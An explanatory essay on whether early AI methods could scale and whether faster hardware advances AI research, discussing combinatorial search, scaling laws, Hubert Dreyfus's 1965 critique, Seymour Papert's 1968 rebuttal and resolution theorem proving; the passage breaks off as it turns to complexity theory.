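# Did early AI methods scale, and does faster hardware advance AI research?

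## Two claims and the arithmetic behind them

Artificial intelligence (AI) research tries to build machines, mainly computer programs, with some or all of the intelligence people have. Since the 1950s, researchers have produced programs that do one thing well, such as playing a board game, and have disagreed about how much further progress to expect from these successes. General intelligence is the ability to handle roughly the range of problems that people handle. In 1965, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared researchers who took early successes for progress toward general intelligence to a man who climbs a tree and claims progress toward the moon.

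Much of the disagreement concerns two claims. The dead-end claim is that a method which succeeds on small problems may never reach general intelligence, however far anyone scales it with more computing power, memory, data or hand-written knowledge. Dreyfus's side uses the term "first-step fallacy" for inferring from an early success that the same means will eventually complete the whole project. The hardware claim is that faster computers alone do little for AI, because the field lacks the necessary ideas. It is easy to move from one claim to the other without noticing, which causes a good deal of confusion.

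### What the programs do

A program is a list of instructions for a computer, and the procedure it expresses is an algorithm. *Computers and Intractability* (Garey and Johnson, 1979) defines an algorithm as a general, step-by-step way of solving a problem. A faster computer carries out more instructions per second. AI researchers use "compute" as a noun for the total calculation that goes into running a program or doing an experiment. A researcher without a faster machine can get more compute by using several machines or by waiting longer.

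Many AI programs work by searching through possibilities until they find a good one. A chess program tries each legal move, then each reply to each move, then each answer to each reply. The average number of choices at each step is called the branching factor, and it is about 35 in chess and 250 in the board game Go, according to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022). These choices multiply. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) gives a simple example in which each player always has ten moves. Looking four steps ahead then takes 10,000 evaluations, and looking six steps ahead takes a million. This growth is called combinatorial explosion. It affects puzzles such as Rubik's Cube as much as two-player games because, as *Physical Complexity of a Cognitive Artifact* (2025) explains, the branching factor and the number of steps together determine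 how much computation such a search needs in the worst case.

A heuristic is a rule of thumb that directs a search or cuts it short. *Chess AI* (2021) analyzes the chess program Stockfish, which follows promising lines of play beyond its nominal depth and abandons unpromising ones sooner. Abandoning a line early saves computation but risks missing the best move. Brute-force programs rely on examining enormous numbers of positions, with little knowledge of the subject.

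To make a program learn from data, the programmer writes a procedure that repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model's outputs fit a large set of examples, rather than writing the rules for the task. This is called training, and more compute allows a bigger model, more examples, or both. A language model, for instance, learns to predict the next word of a text from the words before it.

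### Holding one claim without the other

Suppose the dead-end claim is true of a search program that plays chess, and no amount of speed will ever make it hold a conversation. Then it still doesn't follow that the hardware claim is true or false. Researchers may need a faster machine to discover that the program is a dead end, or to train the learning program that replaces it.

The reverse combination is less obvious, but people have held it. McCarthy (2007), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, reports that a few people expect human-level intelligence to come from writing large numbers of programs of the existing kind and assembling vast stores of facts. On this view, the existing method can succeed, but it needs more hand-written knowledge, which faster processors do not provide.

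McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, rejected that view and believed something close to both claims. He wrote that most AI researchers thought new fundamental ideas were necessary. In his own opinion, the computers of thirty years earlier (about 1977) "were fast enough if only we knew how to program them," though he noted that others wanted much faster computers as well as new ideas.

The hardware claim comes in a strong form and a weak one. McCarthy's strong form is that speed stopped being the obstacle decades ago. The weak form is that speed alone is not enough, which someone can believe and still want faster machines. The strong form is hard to refute, because even if the first intelligent program needed far more speed than a computer of 1977 had, somebody might still write a more efficient one that would have run on that computer. The weak form is close to a truism if "alone"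 means "without anybody writing a better program". It becomes a substantive claim if we also assume that new ideas arise independently of the machines people have to try them on.

McCarthy argued that when a computer needs a great deal of calculation to match a person, the program's designers do not understand the mechanisms that would do the job efficiently. In chess, programs had been "substituting large amounts of computation for understanding". But even if a method that needs far less computation exists, researchers may still have to build and study computation-heavy methods before they find it.

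### What "faster hardware helps" can mean

AI Impacts' *Research topic*, a research agenda for AI forecasting, splits the relation between hardware and software into several questions, including how much each adds to performance and whether hardware progress encourages software progress. The split is useful because "faster hardware helps" can mean three different things.

The plainest meaning of the claim about hardware is that the same program does better on a faster machine. Thompson and colleagues describe a clean test from weather forecasting. To find out whether a computer twice as fast would improve a forecast, forecasters can let a calculation that must normally finish in one hour run for two, so that only the compute changes. Chess figures are harder to interpret. Thompson and colleagues also find that ten times the computing power goes with about 242 more Elo points (the unit of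 chess ratings), but they compare different programs from 1957 to 2019, so the figure mixes faster hardware with better programming. The builders of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion, estimated a similar gain of 200 points for each tenfold increase in their machine's speed.

Faster hardware can also make an impractical method usable. Oil companies map underground rock by sending waves into it and calculating its structure from the waves that return. Thompson and colleagues recount that in the late 1970s, researchers knew how to set up this calculation in three dimensions but described it as "computationally prohibitive." By 1982, computing had become cheap enough to do it.

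*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives an example from AI called multi-query attention, a change to the design of language models that saves memory. Researchers introduced it in 2019 and tried it mainly on small models, where memory was not a major concern, so it seemed to offer little. It became important once models grew. Cases like this are a problem for the hardware claim, because an idea that needs a bigger machine can look just like a bad idea when researchers test it on the machine they have.

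Hardware also limits the number of experiments that researchers can run. In Overcoming Bias' *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms?*, the economist Robin Hanson suggested, as one of several hypotheses, that decent ideas for better algorithms are always plentiful but most are hard to explore on limited hardware. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* says that a fixed stock of computing power would slow even research that AI systems carry out themselves, because it caps the number of experiments that can run in parallel, though it allows that software could still advance very fast under that cap.

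Josephson makes the strongest case that limited compute slows AI research. He and his colleagues sorted improvements to language models into those that help at every size and those that help only with a lot of compute. On a small model with 165 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), combining improvements of the first kind had the same effect as using about 3.5 times as much compute. Josephson estimates that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, is equivalent to 10 to 50 times as much compute, but only at large scale. If that is right, a laboratory with small machines will tend to miss the improvements that matter most.

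The evidence is thin, however. The experiments used one small model, so the classification of what happens at large scale relies on a reading of the literature. Josephson reports an objection from the researcher Tom Davidson, who argues that people may be able to extrapolate from small experiments and notes that algorithms have kept improving even though few organisations do the very largest training runs. Josephson answers that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory now takes dozens or hundreds of top-end chips. This answer seems fair, and with it Josephson also concedes that experiments well short of the largest can be informative.

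The reason people give for the hardware claim is that what is missing is ideas. Only the last of these three ways of helping addresses that reason. Faster machines can improve the results of an unchanged program even when ideas are scarce. But if they also let researchers find and test ideas sooner, the shortage of ideas is no longer an argument against buying the machines.

### A machine 1,000 times faster

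How much a faster computer helps depends on how quickly the computation a method needs grows with the size of the problem. Three kinds of work illustrate this, each run on a computer 1,000 times faster than the present one.

Start with a chess program that searches every line of play. Each further step of look-ahead multiplies the work by 35, so the extra depth $x$ that the new machine can afford satisfies

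$$35^x = 1{,}000, \qquad x = \frac{\ln 1{,}000}{\ln 35} \approx 1.9.$$

*Research Re* (2024) gives the example of a chess program that evaluates a million positions a second and has to make 40 moves in two hours. It can evaluate about 180 million positions a move. With 35 choices at each step, it can search five or six steps ahead, since $35^5$ is about 53 million and $35^6$ about 1,838 million. On a machine a thousand times faster, it can search seven or eight. In Go, with 250 choices at each step, the same speedup adds only about 1.25 steps.

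Some methods have a running time that grows with the square of the problem's size, as when a program compares every item on a list with every other. With such a method, a computer 1,000 times faster can solve a problem $\sqrt{1{,}000}$, or about 32, times as large in the same time. Garey and Johnson compare this with a method whose running time doubles with each added item, where the same speed-up adds only about 10 items, however many the method could handle before. If both methods could handle 100 items in an hour on the old machine, the new one could handle about 3,160 with the first method and 110 with the second.

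The last kind of work is training a language model. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) fitted a formula of the type now called a scaling law. In it, the model's error is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, provided that researchers divide the compute well between the size of the model and the length of its training. A thousandfold increase in compute therefore reduces the error by about 29%, since $1{,}000^{-0.05} \approx 0.71$. The error is a logarithmic score of how much probability the model gave to the words that actually came next, so a 29% reduction does not mean 29% fewer mistakes.

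| Method | How it responds to compute | Gain from 1,000 times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Full search, branching factor 35 | Cost multiplies by 35 with each step | About 1.9 more steps |
| Quadratic method | Cost grows with the square of problem size | Problems about 32 times larger |
| Language-model training | Error falls as compute to the power −0.05 | About 29% less error |

The 29% is also uncertain, because a formula that leaves out the minimum possible error misjudges the slope. Text is partly unpredictable, so some error will remain whatever the model. For one family of language models, *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) finds that leaving out this minimum changes the exponent for model size by nearly a factor of two. If the exponent for compute were 0.1 instead of 0.05, a thousandfold increase in compute would halve the error above the minimum and leave the rest unchanged.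 *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a local empirical model whose slope can differ between experimental settings.

The rows of the table also can't be usefully ranked against each other, because they measure different things and none of them measures usefulness. A machine 1,000 times faster gains fewer than two extra steps, but the chess program running on it would gain about 600 Elo points if the Deep Blue team's rule of thumb held over the whole range. Thompson and colleagues found the same pattern in all five fields they studied, with exponential growth in computing power accompanying roughly linear improvement in results. Whether that improvement counts as "little" depends on what an extra point is worth and on how long the exponential growth can last.

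The arithmetic does show that the value of speed depends on the method. Suppose a heuristic narrows the moves worth examining at each step from 35 to 6. On the old machine, with a budget of $35^6$ positions, the full search looks 6 steps ahead and the selective search about 12. On the faster machine, the full search reaches about 8 steps and the selective search nearly 16. The selective search on the old machine therefore looks further ahead than the full search on the faster one, and this comparison is the strongest support for the hardware claim. But the heuristic also doubles the gain from the faster machine, from 1.9 extra steps to 3.9. The example overstates the heuristic's benefit a little, since choosing the 6 moves takes calculation too. Something similar happens in learning. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) cites the finding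 that error falls faster with model size for transformers than for LSTMs, an older design of language model.

Garey and Johnson observe that most exponential algorithms are variations on exhaustive search, while polynomial-time algorithms generally come from some deeper insight into the structure of the problem. They also note exceptions, so exponential growth alone doesn't rule a method out. Growth laws usually describe the worst case. The simplex method, a standard technique for industrial planning problems, takes exponential time on some inputs but runs quickly on most of those that people actually meet. Garey and Johnson thought such algorithms were rare and knew of no way to identify them in advance. Finding out required running the program on larger problems, which takes compute.

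## 1957–1968: Dreyfus's tree-climbing analogy

In November 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, made four predictions for the next ten years in a talk. A digital computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. And most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about such programs. Simon also said that machines "that think, that learn and that create" already existed, and that in the visible future they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind.

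Many early AI researchers pictured intelligence as a continuum, with simple programs at one end and people much further along. Paul Armer suggested the picture, and Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman took it up in *Computers and Thought*, their 1963 anthology of AI papers. They defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". They admitted that existing programs were still at the low end, but saw no reason to suppose that research would never reach the human level, since nobody had produced evidence or proof of "an insurmountable hurdle along the continuum". Armer was more careful, saying that there might be a limit machines could not pass, but that there was no evidence it was close to what machines could already do.

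Hubert Dreyfus, who taught philosophy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thought the field's basic mistake was to treat intelligence as a continuum, on which a better checkers program counts as progress toward conversation and scientific discovery. The RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, had him give an informal talk in 1964 and printed an expanded version, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, in December 1965, with a note that the views were his own. Dreyfus (1965) reviewed the field's results and argued that each line of work had begun with dramatic success on simple tasks, then run into unexpected difficulties and diminishing returns.

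### The case for stagnation

Dreyfus began with games, where he thought researchers had done their most impressive work. By 1955 Arthur Samuel had a checkers program that could play "a fairly interesting game", and after several improvements, including a learning procedure, it beat a former Connecticut champion.

Chess programs did worse. In 1956 a group at Los Alamos wrote a program that played poor but legal chess on a six-by-six board and beat a beginner. A year later another program did about as well on the full board. Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Simon followed in 1958 with a more elaborate program, and wrote that it would take "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs to produce the theorem and the music that Simon had predicted. In October 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat their program in 35 moves. Dreyfus judged that the only improvement in the nine years since Los Alamos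 was that machines could play bad chess on 64 squares instead of 36. Newell, Shaw and Simon also described the play of all three programs as "mediocre".

The early success in problem solving was the Logic Theorist, also by Newell, Shaw and Simon. It looked for proofs by trial and error, guided by heuristics, and proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise in which Whitehead and Russell derived mathematics from logic. The logician Hao Wang then wrote a program without heuristics that proved all 52 in less than five minutes. Dreyfus concluded that heuristics are a handicap in a field simple enough for a mechanical procedure. But Wang's result is also a problem for Dreyfus, because anyone who had judged what computers could prove by the 14 theorems the Logic Theorist missed would have been wrong.

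The same group's General Problem Solver, or GPS, compared the current state of a problem with the goal and looked for an operation that would bring the two closer. It could solve the puzzle of getting missionaries and cannibals safely across a river. By December 1962, Newell had conceded that most of the problems of organizing such programs were still at least partly unsolved.

Dreyfus got his most interesting evidence from Newell and Simon's own comparison of a person with GPS. They had the person solve a logic problem aloud, then compared the transcript with the steps GPS took on the same problem. They found five discrepancies. In one, the person applied two forms of a rule together, while GPS considered them one at a time. In another, the person went back and corrected an earlier step, which GPS had no equivalent for. Dreyfus thought the person had seen what was essential in the problem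 and the program had not. When Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote a program that could plan, they first sorted its twelve operations into eight essential and four inessential ones. Dreyfus took this to mean that they had done the part that required insight before the programming started.

In 1960 Herbert Gelernter, who had produced a geometry program in 1959, wrote that hardly any expert would now dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years. According to Dreyfus, no machine had done so by the end of 1963.

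Machine translation had cost the most. In 1954 Anthony Oettinger produced a mechanical dictionary, which converted a text into another language piece by piece. Over the next ten years five government agencies spent about $16 million on translation research. According to Dreyfus, the main result was a deeper knowledge of how complicated grammar and meaning are. Oettinger himself called the outlook for fully automatic, high-quality translation "grim", and his laboratory at Harvard dropped its work on Russian. Machines that read print were also late. In 1957 one researcher expected that within about two years a device would take in a whole page at a glance, and in 1959 the best estimates were five years. Dreyfus pointed out that flight to the moon was still science fiction then, but by 1965 the moon project was well under way and there was still no prospect of a print reader.

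Dreyfus said he was measuring the programs against the field's own expectations. The numbers are therefore good evidence that the forecasts were bad, but weaker evidence of how fast the field was moving, and they do not show why it had slowed down.

### The tree and the speed of light

The tree first appears on page 17, in Dreyfus's answer to the definition of progress as displacement toward the goal. By that definition, he wrote, the first person to climb a tree had made "tangible progress toward flight to the moon". Climbing a 30-metre tree does bring the climber closer, by about one part in 13 million of the distance, but getting better at climbing will not take him beyond the top. In a footnote, Dreyfus gave an example of such a claim of progress. The 1963 anthology had called a program that answered questions about baseball, in a drastically restricted vocabulary and grammar, an "important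 initial step" toward discovering how people understand language.

On page 18, Dreyfus turned the joke into a serious question, asking whether AI researchers were on a continuum like that of velocity, where progress gets harder as one approaches the speed of light, or whether they faced a discontinuity, like the man in the tree. Accelerating a spacecraft from 90 to 99 percent of the speed of light takes about 3.7 times as much energy as getting it to 90 percent. More energy would still make the spacecraft go faster, but the man at the top of the tree cannot get any higher by more climbing.

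The hardware claim depends on the dead-end claim. If AI progress is continuous but each advance is harder than the last, a faster computer will extend what existing programs can do, even if only by a move or two of look-ahead. If there is a discontinuity, a faster computer won't get researchers across it, and they need a different method. Progress would slow in either case, so Dreyfus needed some reason beyond the slowdown he had documented to believe in the discontinuity.

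Dreyfus used the tree analogy twice more. On page 30 he compared research that simulates human thinking to "tree-climbing with one's eyes on the moon", because he thought such research patched up surface details and never looked for the structure of the problem. On page 86, at the end of the argument, the man is inching up the last branches and would think it reactionary of anyone to shake the tree and yell "Come down!" Dreyfus thought the man would have done better to climb down and perhaps discover fire and the wheel.

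Later versions of the analogy, including one Dreyfus wrote in 2007, have a monkey in the tree, and critics of language models still use the image. The roboticist Rodney Brooks mentions a variant in which people build longer and longer ladders to reach the moon, but he finds a comparison with aviation more exact. In it, AI research since 1956 has got people into the air in balloons, kites and gliders, and deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) has supplied an engine good enough for powered flight. Brooks uses this comparison to explain his unease with forecasts of human-level intelligence in a few decades. It is more favorable to AI than the tree analogy, because powered flight changed the world even though it didn't take anyone to the moon.

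### Four areas of intelligent activity

Dreyfus expected a discontinuity because he thought people and programs deal with these problems in different ways. In a transcript he used as an example, a chess player thinking aloud notices that one of his opponent's rooks is undefended, then works through the consequences of attacking it, move by move. Dreyfus called this move-by-move analysis "counting out" and agreed that computers could do it, but the player had not found the undefended rook that way. By Newell, Shaw and Simon's own estimate, a person considers far fewer than 100 positions before making a move. Dreyfus thought that cues from all over the board had drawn the player's attention to the rook while staying at the edge of his awareness. He called the ability to use such cues fringe consciousness.

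He described two other abilities he thought programs lacked. One is telling the essential from the accidental, which he had found missing in GPS. The other is ambiguity tolerance. "Stand near me" can mean "press up against me" when a parent says it to a child in a crowd, and "stand one mile away" when one scientist says it to another at Los Alamos. The listener makes the phrase only as precise as the situation requires.

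Dreyfus then sorted intelligent activities by whether they depend on these abilities.

| Area | Examples | Programs available | Prospects for digital computers, according to Dreyfus |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Associationistic | Learning nonsense syllables; word-by-word translation | Decision trees, searches through lists | Good |
| II. Non-formal | Riddles; translating a natural language; recognizing distorted patterns | None | None |
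| III. Simple formal | Tic-tac-toe; checkers; theorems that a fixed procedure can decide | Exact procedures, limited search | Good |
| IV. Complex formal | Chess; Go; complex planning problems | Search with heuristics | Slight |

In Dreyfus's view, the successes fell in Areas I and III, and researchers had wrongly treated them as progress toward Areas II and IV. If he was right about Area II, a checkers program is not even a small step toward one that understands English.

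The line between Areas III and IV separates checkers from chess, though both have exact rules. Dreyfus conceded that a computer could in principle work through chess to the end, but in practice there are too many possibilities, so he wrote that the difference of degree becomes "a difference in kind". If the line depends on how many positions a machine can examine, faster machines will shift the border of one of his two difficult areas, but only slowly, because the possibilities grow exponentially.

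Dreyfus offered three arguments of principle for Area II. First, someone betting on a horse race usually considers the horse's age, jockey and past performance, but in some race it may matter that the horse is allergic to goldenrod or that the jockey has just had a fight with the owner. A machine that checked every such fact would never finish, and one that left some out would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. Second, a word's meaning depends on its context, which consists of other words whose meanings are just as unsettled, so a machine that has to settle each meaning exactly will reason in a circle. Third, in planning, a program that decides which facts are relevant needs some way to make that decision. If the programmer doesn't supply it, the program needs another program to do so, and so on without end.

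The alchemists of the title are a second analogy for the same mistake. After distilling quicksilver from what looked like dirt, they spent several hundred years failing to turn lead into gold, because no chemical process can turn one metal into another. Dreyfus observed that people did eventually get gold from lead, but only by working on the atomic nucleus. The alchemists are a better comparison than the climber in one respect. Everybody can see that a tree has a top, but neither the alchemists nor their critics could see the limit of their methods, since the explanation for their failure came centuries later.

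Dreyfus also rewrote Feigenbaum and Feldman's passage about the continuum as a fifteenth-century alchemist might have written it, with the philosopher's stone in place of human intelligence. His version reads just as well, and nobody at that time had proof of an insurmountable hurdle either. It seems to me that the parody fully answers the argument that a goal must be within reach because nobody has shown that it isn't. It does not answer Armer, who had claimed only that there was no evidence of a limit nearby.

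### The first-step fallacy

Dreyfus later credited the idea of a first-step fallacy to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked on machine translation. The phrase does not occur in Dreyfus's 1965 report, but the report quotes a passage containing the idea from Bar-Hillel's 1960 survey of translation. Bar-Hillel recalled that researchers had solved many problems rather easily in the first years and had come to feel that a working system was "just around the corner". But they had solved the simplest problems, and the few that remained were "very hard indeed". The passage does not use the analogy of climbing a tree to reach the moon. Dreyfus later objected to the word "first" itself, because calling a result a first step assumes that there is a last step and that the same path leads to it.

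Bar-Hillel also had a specific reason for thinking the remaining problems were different. His example was the sentence "The box was in the pen," where the box is a toy box that little John has been looking for and has just found. An English reader knows at once that "pen" means a playpen, because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program could work this out. It takes knowledge of the sizes of things, which no dictionary or grammar supplies, and he dismissed giving a computer a universal encyclopedia as "utterly chimerical".

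Without a reason of that kind, the charge of a first-step fallacy is correct but doesn't settle much. Methods that will reach their goal and methods that will soon stall can both be expected to succeed early, so an early success is poor evidence for either outcome. A small first success is also poor evidence of eventual failure, since the Wright brothers' first flight lasted only twelve seconds. To find out whether a method is like climbing a tree, one has to know how it works and what further progress requires. The analogy doesn't provide that information, so Dreyfus's argument rests on his four areas.

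### Papert's rebuttal

Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked on AI at MIT, wrote a long and angry reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968). He separated three claims that he thought Dreyfus conflated: that there is some limit to what computers can do, that AI research had stagnated, and that the limit lay not far beyond what programs could already do. Papert accepted that limits exist, since neither a computer nor a person can draw a round square. But he argued that a limit has no bearing on research until somebody shows where it is, and that to show this Dreyfus depended on the stagnation, "the keystone of his theoretical structure".

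Papert denied that the field had stagnated. He said that Dreyfus had taken most of his programs from the 1963 anthology of early papers, and that anyone who read only those would find early successes and nothing after them. Dreyfus's bibliography largely supports this. Ten of its 43 entries are chapters of that book, including his sources for the checkers program, the Logic Theorist, GPS and the geometry program. Papert added that the early chess programs had played so few games that they were almost certainly full of programming errors, which were not evidence of the limits of computers. He also thought that a maturing field can look stagnant from outside. The pioneers of aviation built and flew whole aircraft, but a later metallurgist might make a fundamental contribution without being able to do either.

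Papert's most embarrassing example for Dreyfus was a chess program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, which beat him. Dreyfus had written that no chess program could play "even amateur chess", and he protested afterwards that this had been a statement of fact, not a prediction. Papert replied with a dilemma. If the program was a significant development, then Dreyfus's way of locating the boundary had failed its first test. If it was not significant, because it was no world champion, then the boundary lay beyond the ability of most human players, and it was not deluded to expect machines to reach ordinary human competence. This argument is strong against Dreyfus's claims about Area IV but much weaker against his claims about Area II, where nobody had a comparable program.

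Dreyfus and Papert explained the delay in print readers differently. Papert said the difficulty was building a machine that read more cheaply than a human transcriber, and that this had become more realistic as computers got cheaper. By 1968 several dozen kinds were on sale. In the comparison with space flight, the moon project had about 10,000 times the research budget. If Papert was right, Dreyfus had mistaken a problem of cost for a limit on what computers can do, and cheaper hardware was part of the solution.

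Papert argued in his preface that Dreyfus treated whether computers could play chess as a yes-or-no question, without asking how well they could play or on how large a machine. Even if the failures showed that the tasks were too much for the computers researchers had used, Papert argued, this would still leave open whether a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity could do better. He said Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about all digital computers from "the puny machines of the first decade of computer technology".

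The distinction between checkers and chess shows what goes wrong without numbers. Dreyfus had written that in checkers one can explore all possibilities "to a depth of as many as twenty moves". Papert put the average number of legal moves at about 7 in checkers and 30 in chess. With 7 choices at each step, twenty steps give

$$7^{20} \approx 8 \times 10^{16}$$

sequences, and a computer that examined one every microsecond would need about 2,500 years for a single move. If Dreyfus meant only that a program can occasionally follow a forced sequence that far, the same is true of chess. Papert's figures also allow a direct comparison. A machine that can search every line of checkers to a depth of $n$ steps can search chess to a depth of

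$$n \times \frac{\ln 7}{\ln 30} \approx 0.57\,n.$$

So on the same machine, a chess program can search a little more than half as far ahead as a checkers program. This is a real handicap, but it doesn't seem to mark a boundary between two kinds of intelligence.

Papert also answered Dreyfus's arguments of principle. He responded to the argument about the circle of words and context with a pair of equations, $x + y = 101$ and $x - y = 99$. Each unknown depends on the other, but the equations are easy to solve: $x$ is 100 and $y$ is 1. He responded to the horse race example by pointing out that people also overlook decisive facts, so a machine that sometimes does worse than an intelligent person shares a human failing. He accused Dreyfus of comparing machines with a superhuman being. Dreyfus had also claimed that a computer could not see the outline of a transparent cube as facing first one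 way and then the other. Papert replied that a program by Adolfo Guzman, which picked out the separate solid objects in a line drawing, could do this with trivial changes.

These replies show that Dreyfus had not proved his claims of impossibility. They don't show how to write a program that understands English, and Papert didn't claim they did. He said that ambiguity was a serious practical problem for programs that deal with speech or text, and that his essay addressed only Dreyfus's reasons for his conclusions. He defended Simon's honesty against Dreyfus's accusations of overselling, but he did not defend Simon's prediction that a computer would be chess champion within ten years. That deadline had passed two months earlier without a computer champion.

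Papert attributed the difficulties to size. He listed four kinds of barrier to an intelligent robot: things that no finite machine can do, gaps in theory, lack of money, and lack of talented people. Dreyfus saw a barrier of the first kind. Papert mostly blamed the lack of money and people, because he thought that intelligence comes from a large body of knowledge and operations on it. An intelligent system would then have to be large, and might take a hundred man-years of programming or a billion bits of memory. Every experiment that Dreyfus discussed had taken less programming effort than a new programming language, so Dreyfus should have expected nothing from them either way. Papert was therefore asking for bigger machines, though mainly so that they could hold more knowledge. In 1968 nobody could have had evidence that a large system would succeed where the small ones had failed, and Papert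 gave none.

### Old algorithms or digital computers?

Readers still disagree about what Dreyfus was attacking. Some think he was criticizing the algorithms of 1965, which did not lead to human-level intelligence. Others think he was saying that no digital computer could achieve it. His own summary favours the broader reading. Dreyfus wrote that significant developments in Areas II and IV "must await computers of an entirely different sort", and the only existing prototype he could name was the human brain. Elsewhere in the report he said that machines able to handle the tasks of Area II "could not be digital computers". In a later article, which Papert quotes, he denied that a digital computer could behave intelligently but allowed that some other kind might. He still held this position in *What Computers Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1972). He saw no reason in principle why people could not build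 an artificial agent from components sufficiently like those of a human being, and he limited his question to robots that use a digital computer.

The text as it stands does not support the narrower reading, though that reading makes Dreyfus look better in hindsight. He had put chess in Area IV, and a digital computer eventually beat the world champion, thirty years after Simon's deadline.

The argument inside the report is less absolute than its summary. Dreyfus accepted that if the brain obeys the laws of physics, a digital computer could in principle simulate it and so produce the same behaviour. He set this possibility aside because nobody knew the equations, and solving them for even the simplest reaction would take a prohibitive amount of time. Part of his case against digital machines therefore depended on how fast they would become. He also wrote that only experiment could determine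 how far "newer and faster machines", better programming languages and clever heuristics would push back the frontier. He guessed that "the boundary may be near", which is a much weaker claim than that faster computers do little for AI.

In a later essay, Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart made a different distinction, between two factions in AI research. One saw the computer as a system for manipulating mental symbols and took problem solving as its model of intelligence. The other saw it as a medium for modelling the brain and took learning as its model. Both factions used computers, so someone can think the symbolic method is a dead end without thinking computers are. This version of the argument is easier to defend than the 1965 summary. It also leaves a role for faster hardware, because the number of neurons a computer can simulate depends on its speed and memory.

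## 1965–1974: why faster machines did not rescue the early programs

In the 1960s many researchers expected a program that solved small problems to solve large ones on a faster computer with more memory. Early results encouraged them. The test problems had few objects, few possible actions and short solutions, so searching combinations of steps usually found an answer.

Five labelled blocks can stand on a table in 501 different arrangements of stacks, and ten blocks in about 59 million. A planning program that examines every arrangement therefore has about 118,000 times as many to examine with ten blocks as with five. Yet if any workable plan will do, the program can put every block on the table and then build the required stacks, which takes at most two moves per block. A program that examines every arrangement can therefore be hopelessly slow even when the problem is easy.

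Some researchers knew about the explosion early. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the field published in January 1961, Marvin Minsky of MIT put a complete search of checkers at about $10^{40}$ move choices and of chess at about $10^{120}$. Even if all the particles in the galaxy formed one parallel computer, he wrote, the chess calculation would take impossibly long, so "we cannot expect improvements in 'hardware' alone to solve all our problems". Dreyfus made the same point about chess four years later. The more plausible hope was that some general method would keep the search small enough for computers to complete.

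### Resolution theorem proving

The best candidate for such a method came from logic. A theorem-proving program tries to show that a conclusion follows from a set of facts written as logical sentences. If this worked well, it could be used for much more than mathematics, because a researcher could describe a room, a robot and its possible actions in the same language and have the program prove that a sequence of actions reaches the goal.

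*Early History of ATP*, a history of automated theorem proving, describes two ways to build a theorem prover. One was to imitate mathematicians, but nobody knew much about how they find proofs. The other was to use the standard forms to which logicians had reduced reasoning, but Church and Turing had shown in the 1930s that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a statement is provable. A program might still find a proof whenever one exists, as long as it is allowed to run forever when there is none.

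In 1965 J. A. Robinson published resolution, a rule of inference designed for computers. It merged two processes that earlier provers had kept separate. In his abstract, reproduced in Plaisted's *History and Prospects for First-Order Automated Deduction* (2015), Robinson gives his aims as efficiency and a wider range of practical use.

The rule works on clauses, which are lists of alternatives of which at least one is true. Suppose one clause is "$p$ or $a$" and another is "not $p$ or $b$". Whether $p$ is true or false, either $a$ or $b$ must hold, so the program can add the clause "$a$ or $b$". To prove a conclusion, the program adds the denial of the conclusion to the facts and looks for a contradiction, which appears as an empty clause, one with no alternatives left. This rule is enough on its own because, by a theorem given in the lecture slides of Brachman and Levesque (2005), resolution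 can reach the empty clause exactly when the clauses contradict one another.

The program checks whether it has the empty clause. If it doesn't, it finds two clauses that resolve to a new clause, adds the result and checks again. Brachman and Levesque call the procedure non-deterministic because it doesn't specify which two clauses to combine, and that choice greatly affects how much computation it needs.

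A program might start with three clauses: Ann is human; if someone is human, so is that person's mother; and if someone is human, so is that person's father. In each round, the program combines every pair of clauses that it can. The first round adds two facts, that Ann's mother is human and that her father is human, and four rules, one for each kind of grandparent. The next round combines all nine clauses in the same way. After $k$ rounds the program has $3(2^{2^k}-1)$ clauses.

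| Rounds completed | Clauses |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 45 |
| 3 | 765 |
| 4 | 196,605 |
| 5 | 12,884,901,885 |

All these clauses follow from the first three, and almost all of them are useless for any particular proof. A computer just fast enough to finish the fourth round would need to be about 65,500 times faster to finish the fifth in the same time. If someone asks whether Bob is human, the program will never stop, because there is always another generation of Ann's ancestors to consider. A faster machine would get through more generations in the same time but would still never finish.

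The order in which a program applies its rules matters far more here than the speed of the machine. Suppose a program must prove that a particular ancestor of Ann's, twenty generations back, is human. If it starts from Ann and adds one generation at a time, it will have produced about 2.1 million facts after all twenty. If it starts from the denial of the conclusion, it needs 21 steps, because only one rule applies at each point until it gets back to Ann. Most real problems are harder, because several rules apply whichever end the program starts from.

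Real problems also start with more than three clauses. Thirty-six clauses form 630 pairs. If only one pair in ten gives a new clause, the next round has 99 clauses and 4,851 pairs, and two rounds later the program has more than 17,000 clauses. In practice, researchers failed to prove theorems that involved more than a few dozen facts, and optimism about resolution soon faded.

### What complexity theory proved

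A better rule than resolution might have avoided the explosion, but in 1971 and 1972 Stephen Cook and Richard Karp gave reasons to doubt that any rule could avoid it on every problem.

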